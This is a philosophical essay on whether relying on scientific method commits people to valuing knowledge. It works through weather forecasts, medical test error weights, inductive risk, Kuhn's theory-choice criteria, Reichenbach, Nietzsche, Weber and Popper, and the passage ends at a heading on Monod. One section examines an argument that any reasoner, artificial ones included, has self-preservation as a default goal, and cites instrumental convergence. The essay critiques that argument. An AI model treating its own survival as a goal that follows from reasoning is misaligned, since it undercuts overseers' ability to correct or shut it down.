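# Does a science-based epistemology commit its users to a value system?

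## What does it mean to say that a way of knowing commits its users to values?

A science-based epistemology is a policy of forming beliefs about the world by observation, testing and inference, and leaving those beliefs open to correction by other people. Its users commonly defend it by saying that it tracks objective facts better than its rivals do. Perhaps nobody can make this claim, or act on it, without already holding that knowledge is worth having, even though the claim itself appears to be only about accuracy. A bolder argument moves from the worth of knowledge to the worth of staying alive to have it, which would make survival a goal for every such reasoner, human or artificial. The subject draws on epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and on metaethics, which studies what value judgements are and what could make them true.

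Two hypothetical neighbours, Ruth and Owen, agree that a modern weather model forecasts better than a farmers' almanac. Ruth makes hay and needs several dry days in a row to cut and cure it. Owen is retired, keeps the almanac for its recipes, and doesn't mind being caught in the rain.

They have good grounds for agreeing. The Old Farmer's Almanac, an American annual that dates from 1792, prints forecasts for a year ahead, using a secret formula based partly on sunspots. In *How Accurate Is The Old Farmer’s Almanac?*, its digital editor, Jennifer Keating, says it correctly predicts the direction in which a season departs from normal about 80% of the time. Outsiders get lower figures. The University of Washington's *On the Weather Forecasts made by the Old Farmer’s Almanac* (2010) reports that two Illinois meteorologists checked 60 monthly forecasts for 32 American weather stations in 1981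 and found the direction right 50.7% of the time for temperature and 51.9% for precipitation, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. It also reports that for Pacific Northwest winters between 1990 and 2002, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about zero for temperature and slightly negative for precipitation. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Farmers’ Almanacs Are No Better than a Coin Toss* reports a better result for southern Quebec, where the predicted monthly temperatures from November 2025 to April 2026 fitted well except in February, which was about seven degrees colder than forecast. But six months is a small sample, and simply predicting the usual temperature for each month might have done about as well.

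The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is on the other side, and it scores its own forecasts against observations every year. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* describes a machine-learning model whose medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's already strong physics-based model. It also calls the centre's skill at forecasting whole seasons "modest" for that year, so the neighbours would be rash to claim that the centre's forecasts are far better than the almanac's for a whole season. There is little doubt that they are better for the coming week, which is the forecast Ruth needs.

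Owen agrees with Ruth only on a claim about accuracy, that the model's forecasts match the weather more closely than the almanac's. Ruth also accepts a claim about conduct, that she ought to use the model. Neither has said that accurate beliefs about the weather are good in themselves, and Ruth doesn't need to, since she stops looking once the hay is in the barn. An enthusiast who looks up yesterday's rainfall in a town she will never visit might say it. Valuing accuracy also doesn't commit a person to the claim about the model, since someone could value accuracy above everything and still wrongly believe that the almanac is the better guide.

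Meteorologists make a version of this distinction. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separates a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happened, from its value, the benefit people get from using it to make decisions. Even a forecast of the highest quality has no value to Owen in this sense. Murphy's "value" covers only usefulness, so it leaves out the enthusiast's interest in rainfall.

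### From "is" to "ought"

Owen's position looks consistent, and the usual explanation goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that moral writers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took this as the logical claim that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and others endorsed that claim under the name "Hume's Law". If they are right, "Owen ought to use the model" does not follow from "the model is more accurate", however strong the evidence for its accuracy. Reaching that conclusion requires a further premise that already contains an "ought", such as "people ought to use the most accurate method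 they have".

Scholars still disagree about what Hume meant. Some take him to rule out only strict demonstration, which would leave room for good probable arguments from facts to values. Others think he was describing how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice, which requires feeling as well as reasoning. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, argues from a parallel with Hume's treatment of induction that the passage rules out every form of inference from "is" to "ought". On any of these readings, the step from accuracy to obligation in Ruth and Owen's case needs its own defence. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical reading depends on the assumption that no purely factual statement is itself evaluative. Someone who thinks that "the evidence justifies this belief" both states a fact and makes an evaluation will find the gap narrower in epistemology than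 Hume found it in morals.

The further premise will usually mention something worth having, and it matters whether that thing has instrumental value, final value, or both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the standard definitions. Something has instrumental value if and only if it brings about something else that is valuable, and final value if and only if it is valuable for its own sake. Cash under a mattress is good only for what it buys. Health has both kinds of value, since it is useful and people also want it for itself. Instrumental value depends on the value of something else, so an accurate forecast is worth something to Ruth only if the dry hay, the winter feed, or the living she makes from it is worth something.

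Many writers say "intrinsic value" where this text says "final value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as ways of expressing the same idea. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, objects that this conflates the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the contrast between ends and means. One reason to side with her is that people keep a letter from a dead friend for its own sake, yet it is precious because of who wrote it, which is a fact about the letter's history and not about the paper and ink. "Final" is the better word here because the question is whether people pursue knowledge as an end.

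The verb "to value" is also ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective value, which consists in satisfying someone's desires or plans, from objective value, which does not depend on what anyone wants. The rainfall figures have subjective final value for the enthusiast, but it does not follow that they have any value for Owen or that he is missing something.

Ruth's "ought" is conditional. Immanuel Kant called an imperative hypothetical when it presents an action as the means to something that one wants or might want, and categorical when it presents the action as necessary regardless of any further end. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, illustrates the hypothetical kind with a traveller. We tell him that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. We withdraw the advice if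 he turns out to be going elsewhere, or if the train is a poor way to get there. Likewise, if we tell Ruth that she ought to check the model and then learn that she has sold the field, the advice no longer applies.

Foot also saw that an "ought" can be free of any such condition and still give a person no reason to act. Etiquette requires a guest to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense and does not care about it, yet he may be right to say that he has no reason to follow it. Foot argued that moral judgements have no better claim than etiquette to be categorical imperatives, a conclusion that Kant's followers reject. Whether or not she was right about morality, her example shows that a categorical reason has to be more than a rule that covers everyone. It has to count for a person whatever that person wants.

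Suppose Owen does not care how cold the week will be, but he trusts the almanac's prediction of bitter cold despite its record. He breaks the epistemic norm that one should proportion belief to the evidence. Epistemic instrumentalists think he has not thereby gone against any reason he has, because in their view such norms have authority only because following them serves our goals.

Ruth wants dry hay, and the model will help her get it. Even to conclude from these facts that she ought to check the model, we need the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends or else give up the ends. Hume's interpreters disagree about whether he accepted this principle. Instrumentalists read him as holding that reason requires us to take the known means to our ends, while sceptics read him as holding that reason requires nothing of our actions. If the principle does bind everybody, then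 all advice based on people's desires relies on a requirement that applies whatever they desire.

### "Commit" and "default goal"

The strongest reading of the claim that a way of knowing commits its users to a value is *logical entailment*. The statement that the method is accurate would by itself imply that knowledge is good, and Owen would be contradicting himself. A weaker reading is that the value is a *presupposition of the practice*. A chess player has to treat checkmate as the aim during the game, even if she is playing only to please her nephew. Similarly, a forecaster who didn't care about large errors would be failing at forecasting, whatever she thinks knowledge is worth.

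Ruth is committed in a different way. The model is a *means to a goal she already has*, so she is bound to care about its accuracy for as long as she has the goal and the model serves it. Finally, people sometimes use "commits" to describe a *psychological or evolutionary tendency*, such as users of a method growing fond of what it delivers, or natural selection favouring creatures that want to find things out. This is a claim about causes, and causes can produce attitudes that nobody would defend. The McGill Office for Science and Society attributes the appeal of almanacs partly to readers remembering the hits and forgetting the misses, which explains their trust but doesn't justify it.

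"Default goal" is just as ambiguous. It may mean a goal we should *expect* agents to have unless something unusual intervenes, as we expect a stray dog to look for food. It may mean a goal we may *presume justified* until something defeats the presumption. Or it may mean a goal a *designer sets* at the start, such as a thermostat's factory temperature setting. A goal can be a default in one sense but not in another. Most children want more sugar than is good for them, so we expect that goal, but it has a weak claim to justification. A designer can also give a machine a goal that no creature would have developed unaided.

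The middle sense needs an account of what defeats a presumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways a value can be defeated. First, a contrary value may override it. Roger goes to hospital with a dislocated shoulder, and the doctors fix it, but he catches meningitis in the waiting room. The mended shoulder is still good for him, but the brain damage from the meningitis outweighs it. Second, the value may be undermined. Sylvia keeps having annual medical examinations after becoming invulnerable to every illness a doctor could find, so they no longer do her any medical good. A presumption in favour of staying alive could be defeated in either way. A parent who dies to save a child treats the value of her own life as overridden. Someone who wanted to live only to finish a piece of work may find that she no longer has that reason to live once the work is done.

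### The argument and where it is open to doubt

With these terms in hand, the argument from science to survival can be written out:

1. A science-based epistemology tracks the facts better than any alternative.
2. Anyone who uses it shows by doing so that they value knowledge.
3. Knowledge requires a knower, and the knower has to survive.
4. So self-preservation is a default goal for anyone who reasons in this way.

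Doubts about step 1 concern the word "better". Haiden and Chevallier found that the machine-learning model predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based one but generally makes larger errors about their intensity. A sceptic will say that whether one model tracks the facts about a storm better than the other depends on which errors one minds more, so values enter before step 2. A defender can reply that each individual comparison is a matter of fact. Another worry is that science's record looks good by tests that science itself devised.

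Step 2 infers what people value from what they do, and Ruth's case poses an obvious difficulty. She uses the model daily because she wants hay. A critic may grant that she values the forecasts as a means but deny that she values them as an end. The critic may also question whether she values knowledge at all. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a merely true belief about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows the way. Similarly, true forecasts would serve Ruth equally well whether or not they amounted to knowledge. Her conduct gives even less reason to think that she values knowledge-generation, the production of new knowledge, which she is happy to leave to meteorologists.

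One can challenge step 3 by asking whose survival it concerns, and for how long. Someone who wants there to be knowledge of the climate may be content for others to have it after her death, while someone who wants to learn one particular thing herself must live until she learns it, but perhaps no longer. One can also question how closely true belief is tied to survival. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical creatures that form the belief "there is a predator nearby" at every sudden noise. Most of these beliefs are false, but the habit still helps keep the creatures alive.

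The move to step 4 relies on the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends, so anyone who doubts that principle won't accept the move. Others accept the principle but doubt how widely the conclusion applies. Some writers on AI defend instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. Staying in existence is a leading candidate. A critic can ask how often staying in existence serves an agent's final goal, and whether the fact that agents predictably have a goal justifies them in having it or means that a designer should set it.

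Finally, someone could accept each step but doubt that the conclusion follows from them. Step 2 sounds most plausible when "value" means only treating accuracy as the standard of success when forecasting. If the conclusion then says that Owen has a reason to preserve himself whatever he wants, the terms have changed meaning, and the conclusion would not follow even if each premise were true in some sense.

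## Does the claim that science tracks facts better depend on valuing knowledge?

Claiming that one method tracks the facts better than another requires a standard of comparison. Ranking the weather centre's two cyclone models, for instance, requires deciding how much errors of position matter relative to errors of intensity.

Suppose 1,000 people take a medical test and 100 of them are ill. Test X misses 5 of the ill people and raises 180 false alarms, test Y misses 20 and raises 45, and test Z misses 30 and raises 270. The last three columns show the total error when a miss counts as much as one false alarm, nine false alarms, and twenty false alarms.

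| Test | Misses | False alarms | Miss counts 1 | Miss counts 9 | Miss counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 180 | 185 | 225 | 280 |
| Y | 20 | 45 | 65 | 225 | 445 |
| Z | 30 | 270 | 300 | 540 | 870 |

If all errors count equally, Y is much better than X. If a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, X scores 5*w* + 180 and Y scores 20*w* + 45, where a lower score is better. The scores are equal when *w* is 9, and X is better at any higher weight. A hospital might set *w* at 20 or more when screening for an infection that kills within days, and below 9 when the illness is mild and every alarm leads to a painful biopsy. Two doctors could agree on how many misses and false alarms each test produces and still disagree about which test is better.

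The doctors would have to agree that Z is worst, because it makes more errors of both kinds than either rival and so comes last whatever positive weights they choose. Only some rankings, therefore, depend on values. Likewise, if a weather model gives fewer false alarms of rain than an almanac and also misses fewer wet days, we can call it more accurate without knowing how much Ruth minds wet hay.

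Which test is better also depends on facts about the population. X finds 95% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy, while Y finds 80% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy. Where half the people are ill, each test makes 125 errors per thousand, so X is better if a miss counts even slightly more than a false alarm. People who seem to disagree about values may therefore disagree about how common the disease is.

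A clinic that earns money from follow-up scans might prefer Z because of its false alarms. The clinic's owner can still admit that Z is the least accurate of the three, because applying a standard does not require caring about it. Owen can likewise grant that the weather model is accurate without caring about accuracy. The ranking of X and Y does depend on values, but the deciding value is concern for patients rather than for knowledge.

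### Believing truths and avoiding errors

Sometimes the weights do concern knowledge itself. The American philosopher William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that anyone who wants to know things has two separate aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who wanted only to avoid errors could succeed by believing nothing, and someone who wanted only to believe truths could succeed by believing every statement along with its denial.

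Suppose the makers of Y also sell a cautious version that reports "unclear" for 200 people and is wrong about 10 of the other 800. Y gives 935 correct verdicts and 65 wrong ones, while the cautious version gives 790 and 10. Y therefore gives 145 more correct verdicts but makes 55 more errors, so the cautious version is better only for someone who considers an error more than about 2.6 times as bad as a correct verdict is good. Even someone who had no patients to treat and only wanted to know who was ill would have to decide how much weight to give errors relative to correct verdicts.

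Counting truths also requires a list of questions. An almanac might give the correct time of sunrise for every day of the year. If every truth counted the same, those 365 correct answers could make up for months of bad rain forecasts. Ruth would leave the sunrise times out of her count because she is asking about rain.

Rudner (1953) reports in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that philosophers who want to keep values out of scientific method usually argue that choosing a problem is not part of the procedure for solving it. This argument works for a claim about a single question, such as whether it will rain next week. It works less well for the sweeping claim that science tracks "the facts" better than its rivals, because the choice of questions is part of that comparison. A defender of science could avoid this problem by showing that science does at least as well on every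 question people put to both methods, but that would take evidence on each question.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner thought that arguments from the choice of problems were too weak, and offered another, now called the argument from inductive risk. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens or parents. He also quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary significance levels, such as 5%.

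Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician wants it for children and a vet wants it for monkeys. Suppose using a bad batch is 99 times as bad as discarding a good one when the patients are children, and 4 times as bad when they are monkeys. The physician should then use the vaccine only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 99%, and the vet only if it exceeds 80%. At a probability of 95%, the vet should go ahead and the physician should not. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis that the batch is safe once and for all would mislead one of them, but both could use the probability to decide.

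Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. He seems right that being 80% confident the ice will hold, and betting accordingly, differs from accepting a further statement about one's confidence. But a published report has to contain a number, and somebody has to decide when the calculation behind it is good enough to print. Jeffrey also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, without attaching a probability.

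Heather Douglas, an American philosopher, revived the argument by looking at earlier stages of research. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin at three dose levels, kept a control group, and examined slides of their livers after two years. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides harmless risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them cancerous risks needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Pathologists make these judgements before there is any probability to report, which makes it difficult for Jeffrey to leave all the value judgements to the users. Douglas also presses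 Rudner's regress and says that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it, but Jeffrey did, briefly.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton (2021) thinks that Rudner switches between two senses of "scientist". In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports. In the broad sense, she also considers how her reports will affect other people, and she faces ethical choices only in this second role. Nobody weighed human suffering before accepting that electrons are spin-half particles, and Niels Bohr could not have adjusted his standards of evidence in 1913 to allow for the atomic bombs to which his model of the atom would eventually contribute. The electron example counts strongly against Rudner's claim if that claim covers all of science. The rat slides are a harder case for Norton, because classifying a slide is clearly scientific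 work in the narrow sense. The pathologist may follow a fixed rule and never think about regulation, but whoever wrote the rule determined how many errors of each kind it would tend to produce.

So how much science depends on values probably varies by field. *Degrees of Value-Ladenness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2025) argues that basic physics is often less value-laden in one specific respect, because of the signal-to-noise ratios physicists can achieve. When a signal stands far above the noise, strict and lenient thresholds give the same answer, whereas different readers reached different answers about the rat livers.

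None of this permits people to believe whatever they want to be true. Miller explains in *Science, Values, and Pragmatic Encroachment on Knowledge* that Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, as reasons for accepting a theory, from an indirect role, in helping to set how much evidence the theory needs. Douglas rejects the direct role when scientists judge evidence, because it amounts to wishful thinking. Ratti adds in *Science and Values* that, on Douglas's view, the indirect role shrinks as evidence accumulates and uncertainty falls.

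Douglas's argument even depends on our not valuing knowledge above everything else. If we did, she says, scientists could ignore the harm their mistakes might do. But we treat knowledge as one good among several. She points out that we limit experiments on human subjects and that the United States cancelled the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, in the 1990s.

### Keeping outside values to a minimum

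According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep ethical, political and economic values out of the decision to accept a claim, even if they never fully succeed. Its supporters accept that such values can influence the choice of topics and the treatment of research subjects.

Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues for minimising the influence of outside values on science without excluding them. He proposes that these values may raise the level of evidence a discipline requires before accepting a claim, but may not lower it. Claims that meet the requirement enter a shared body of knowledge that people can use for any purpose. A regulator may still ban a pesticide on weaker evidence, but her decision does not count as a scientific finding that the pesticide is harmful. He argues that this protects the truth of the shared knowledge and leaves decision-makers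 free to apply their own values instead of the scientists'.

The proposal has a clear advantage over Rudner's picture, since the physician and the vet can draw on the same record, but it still leaves a choice between James's two aims. Stamenkovic says that scientists would rather leave a question open than answer it wrongly, and he grants that they cannot raise their requirements indefinitely, because stricter requirements mean learning fewer truths. He would say that considerations internal to science settle how strict to be, but somebody still has to judge how much a missed truth matters compared with a mistake.

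He also denies that truth is a value, arguing that values are optional whereas truth is a defining aim of science, as checkmate is of chess. Gava, in *Review of: “Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’”*, objects that even a scientific realist, who thinks successful theories describe the world as it really is, would now find it far too strong to make truth the primary goal of science. Gava recommends Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), which holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what we can observe. If philosophers cannot agree on what science aims at, it is hard to infer a commitment to knowledge from scientific practice.

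The philosopher Gregor Betz is stricter than Stamenkovic. According to Miller, Betz says that some scientific statements are beyond reasonable doubt "for all practical purposes", and that scientists can report the rest with error probabilities. Miller replies that Betz concedes the point with this phrase, since whether a statement is safe enough for every purpose depends on what the purposes are. Miller is right in principle, but the concession does little to weaken Betz's position in practice. If a statement is secure enough for every purpose anyone has, people can rely on it without first agreeing about values, just as the two doctors can reject Z.

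Miller defends *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake. For example, Jack asks a stranger at a station in Ottawa whether the train he is about to board goes to Toronto, and the stranger correctly says yes. On this view, Jack now knows where the train is going if little depends on it, but if he has an important meeting in Toronto, he does not know until he has checked further. Critics dispute this account, but even if it is correct, the stranger's answer is equally accurate whatever the stakes. Values might therefore help determine whether science gives people knowledge without affecting how closely its results match the facts.

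### Simplicity and coherence

Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, pointed out that values might also enter when scientists choose between whole theories, since accuracy often fails to decide the choice. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. These criteria can conflict, and two rival theories can each be more accurate about different things. In the eighteenth century, the oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory, which said that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide whether accuracy about weights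 mattered more than accuracy about the resemblance of metals.

Simplicity was no clearer a guide when astronomers compared Copernicus's sun-centred system with Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion, while Ptolemy needed two. But astronomers' work was calculating a planet's position on a given night, and that took about as much labour in either system.

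Kuhn concluded that the criteria act as values, which influence a choice, and not as rules, which determine it. Some philosophers fear that the criteria may not even yield a consistent overall ranking. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote among the criteria produces no overall winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses Samir Okasha's argument, which uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that no function meeting certain desirable conditions can turn such rankings into a single overall ranking. Still, a theory that came last on every criterion would not be the best choice, however the criteria were weighted.

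Hilary Putnam drew a broader conclusion in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002). According to First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, he argued that calling a hypothesis coherent, simple or plausible is a value judgement about how one ought to reason. On his account, we cannot check independently whether these judgements lead to correct descriptions of the world, because we use them to decide which descriptions are correct. Putnam did not think this made them arbitrary. According to Times Higher Education's *A split path to a single unified truth*, he held that claims about values can also be true or false, warranted or unwarranted, and that simplicity is a value but not an ethical one.

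Norton dislikes calling criteria such as consistency and simplicity "values". He says that people usually pursue their values as ends and choose them with some freedom, whereas scientists want simple theories because they hope simplicity will bring them closer to the truth. Whether it does depends on the world, just as deciding to value the reading of entrails would not make it reliable. Consistency is easy to justify, since an inconsistent theory must contain at least one falsehood. Simplicity is harder to justify, and Norton thinks it works only where particular background facts make it a good guide. Ratti reports a similar doubt from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who observed that a theory that unifies less than its rival need not be false.

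Part of this dispute is about words, since something people want only as a means still has instrumental value. But Norton's distinction matters for the argument from science to survival. Suppose a chemist prefers simple theories only because they tend to be true, and wants true theories only because they help her make better dyes. Putnam can fairly say that she makes value judgements whenever she compares theories, but none of these judgements commits her to valuing knowledge for its own sake, though her work may do so in some other way.

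### When a method vouches for itself

Norton says that the world determines which criteria succeed, but people have to find out which ones do by reasoning from experience. The method therefore helps to produce its own reference. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is among its premises, and *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so the argument "induction has worked so far, and therefore it will go on working" is rule-circular.

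Absurd rules can pass the same test. A counter-inductivist expects whatever has usually happened to stop happening. Her predictions have nearly always failed, so by her own rule she should expect them to succeed from now on. An oracle can pass more directly, by answering "yes" when its followers ask whether it is reliable.

The oracle would presumably give the same answer whether or not it was reliable, so its answer is not evidence. The weather centre's forecasts, by contrast, could have done badly against the observations, and for whole seasons the centre's own scores showed only modest skill. Anyone who gives observation any weight has some reason to trust a method that passes its own test after a real risk of failing. A determined sceptic will reply that the demand for risky tests is itself scientific, and no further test will satisfy him.

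The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to avoid this problem in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He argued that anyone who wants to predict how often things happen should use induction, because it will succeed if any method can, though he did not claim to prove that it is reliable. This kind of argument, which defends a policy by showing that it is useful for a purpose, is called a pragmatic vindication.

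Suppose it has rained on 30 of the last 100 days. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate that the long-run frequency of rain is 30%, and to correct the estimate as more days pass. If the frequency has a limit, then by definition, for any margin of error, however small, there comes a day after which the estimate stays within that margin of the limit. If there is no limit, no method can find one. An oracle does not undermine this argument. If it answers correctly 90% of the time in the long run, that is also a frequency, and people who keep a record of its answers will discover it and start to consult the oracle.

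The argument requires a person to place some value on successful prediction, though it hardly matters how much. The amount does matter in a wager Jeffrey draws from Plato's *Meno*, where Meno doubts that anyone can find out what they do not already know, and Socrates replies that people are better and braver for trying. Jeffrey reads this as a bet on inquiry, assigns knowledge a utility of 1,000, and finds that inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is only one in a thousand. If wasted effort has a utility of −1, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 0.999, so the bet is barely worth taking, and it would not be worth taking if the utility of knowledge were 500.

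Reichenbach recognised a serious gap in his argument, which is that many other rules also reach the limit eventually. One of them takes the observed frequency and adds 50 divided by the number of days. After 100 days it estimates an 80% chance of rain where Reichenbach's rule estimates 30%. After 10,000 days the two estimates differ by only half a percentage point, and in the end they agree. The vindication therefore supports both rules equally. Reichenbach preferred his own because it was simpler, but simplicity is one of Kuhn's criteria, and the argument was supposed to work without it. We also can't know how long the long run will be, and Ruth has to cut her hay this week. Nor does Reichenbach's argument address whether somebody with no interest in prediction has any reason to follow the evidence.

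### Predictions that both sides accept

People who disagree about method can still agree on what counts as a correct prediction. An almanac reader and a meteorologist can read the same rain gauge without accepting each other's theory of the weather. If they write down their predictions beforehand and agree on how to score them, the scores will show whose predictions were better over that period.

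To draw a conclusion about next month, they also need induction. Suppose that each day for a month the model gave the actual weather 1.2 times the probability that the almanac did. Multiplying the 30 daily ratios gives about 237 to 1 in the model's favour. Someone who began by thinking the almanac's probabilities ten times as likely to be right as the model's should end up favouring the model's by about 24 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the probability of a false hypothesis will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. People who started far apart can therefore come closer to agreement, provided that they already accept this way of learning from evidence and that the hypotheses make different predictions.

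When two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, each daily ratio is 1, and no amount of rain data can favor either one. More generally, Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that a theory's content goes beyond what observation can confirm, so philosophers use criteria such as simplicity and generality to choose between theories that fit the data. Good predictions also do not support every claim attached to them. In Norton's example, a hypothesis joins a statement about astronomy to an unrelated one about economics, and confirming the astronomy does not support the economics. Similarly, an oracle that matched the weather model every day and added that a river god sends the rain would deserve as much trust as the model about rain, but its forecasts would not be evidence for the god. A meteorologist who wants to cite her successful forecasts as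 evidence for her theory's claims about things nobody can observe has to show that those claims helped to produce the forecasts.

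## Does doing science commit a person to valuing knowledge for its own sake?

Reichenbach meant his defence of induction for people who already want to predict things. Other writers have thought that science needs a much larger commitment, a decision in favour of truth that comes before any evidence and no evidence can justify. If they are right, people who use science value knowledge whether or not they notice it.

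### A choice that comes before the evidence

Friedrich Nietzsche argued that science, too, rests on a faith, in a section of *The Gay Science* called *In what way we, too, are still pious*. He observes that scientists admit a conviction only after its holder treats it as only a hypothesis, and even then they remain suspicious of it. But people need some motive for treating all their convictions this way. Nietzsche thinks the motive must itself be a conviction that nothing is more necessary than truth and that everything else has only secondary value.

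Nietzsche then asks where this faith comes from. He rejects the answer that people seek truth out of prudence, to avoid the dangers of being deceived. Nobody could know in advance, he argues, that distrust is more useful than trust, and truth and untruth have both constantly proved useful. Someone who calculated advantages would therefore want truth on some occasions and illusion on others, not "truth at any price". He concludes that people who seek truth have resolved not to deceive anyone, including themselves, and that this resolve is moral. Since deception is so often useful in life, he adds, the resolve could even be "a hidden will to death".

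Nietzsche is right that wanting the truth when it is useful differs from wanting it unconditionally. He is less convincing when he claims that the unconditional desire could not have grown out of the useful one. People often come to love for its own sake something they first wanted as a means, as a miser does with money, and the love of truth could have developed the same way. Science also doesn't seem to need an unconditional love of truth. A farmer who tests a fertiliser has to accept the results even if they disappoint her, but she doesn't have to rank truth above her children's welfare or want to know the date of her own death. She can be as suspicious of claims about fertiliser as Nietzsche's scientist would be without ever thinking about truth in general.

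In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that all scientific work presupposes that the rules of logic and method are valid, which he thought fairly unproblematic. It also presupposes that its results are "worth being known", which nobody can prove scientifically. People accept or reject this according to their ultimate attitude to life. Weber said much the same of medicine and law. Doctors presuppose that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but medical findings cannot establish whether a life is worth living. Jurists can work out which rule will bring about a desired result, but not whether there should be laws at all. He thought it even harder to prove that it makes sense to live in the world that physicists and astronomers describe, a view that counts against attempts to derive the value of survival from science.

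Weber says that natural scientists take the ultimate laws of nature to be worth knowing for their own sake if the search is to be a vocation. He recognises that other people do science for practical purposes, to know what to expect. A tram passenger relies on the tram without knowing what makes it move, and Weber remarks that the passenger has no need to know. His claim about valuing knowledge for its own sake therefore applies to people with a calling, not to everyone who uses the method.

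Weber's scientist also values generating knowledge more than possessing any particular truth, which is unusual for a calling. He knows that others will overtake his results within ten, twenty or fifty years, and he ought to hope that they do, even if he isn't alive when it happens.

Weber asks what science can offer a person "who does not care to know facts as such". His answer includes techniques, training in how to think, and clarity about what one must accept to achieve one's aims. Suppose a harbour master wants to get rid of rats, and a zoologist tells her that the only effective poison will also kill the seabirds. She must then decide whether getting rid of the rats justifies killing the seabirds. Whatever she decides, she has made good use of science without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

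Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought the choice concerned reason as a whole. By rationalism he meant a readiness to listen to criticism and learn from experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he contrasted his own modest version with "comprehensive" rationalism, the view that people should accept only what reason or experience can prove. Neither reason nor experience can prove that principle, so anyone who follows it should reject it. Popper added that arguments impress only people already willing to take them seriously. He therefore described the rationalist's starting point as an irrational faith in reason in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

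Popper didn't mean that the choice was arbitrary. In a passage that *Karl Popper on moral decision making* (2010) reprints, he says that arguments cannot determine such a decision but can help with it by making people picture concretely what each option would lead to. His example is the chaplain in George Bernard Shaw's play *Saint Joan*, who loudly demands that Joan be burned and understands what he has asked for only when he sees it. Popper chose reason largely because he thought abandoning it leads to violence.

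According to *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), the American philosopher William Bartley thought this left too much to faith, and Popper wrote an addendum to the book in 1962 after long discussions with him. Bartley proposed that rationalists stop trying to justify their position and simply hold it open to criticism, along with everything else they believe. A person could then adopt rationalism like a hypothesis and keep it as long as it survived criticism. On either account, she adopts a way of dealing with disagreement and error. Popper adopted it mainly because he didn't want people to hurt one another, and someone could share that reason while valuing knowledge only as a means.

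### Monod's ethic of knowledge

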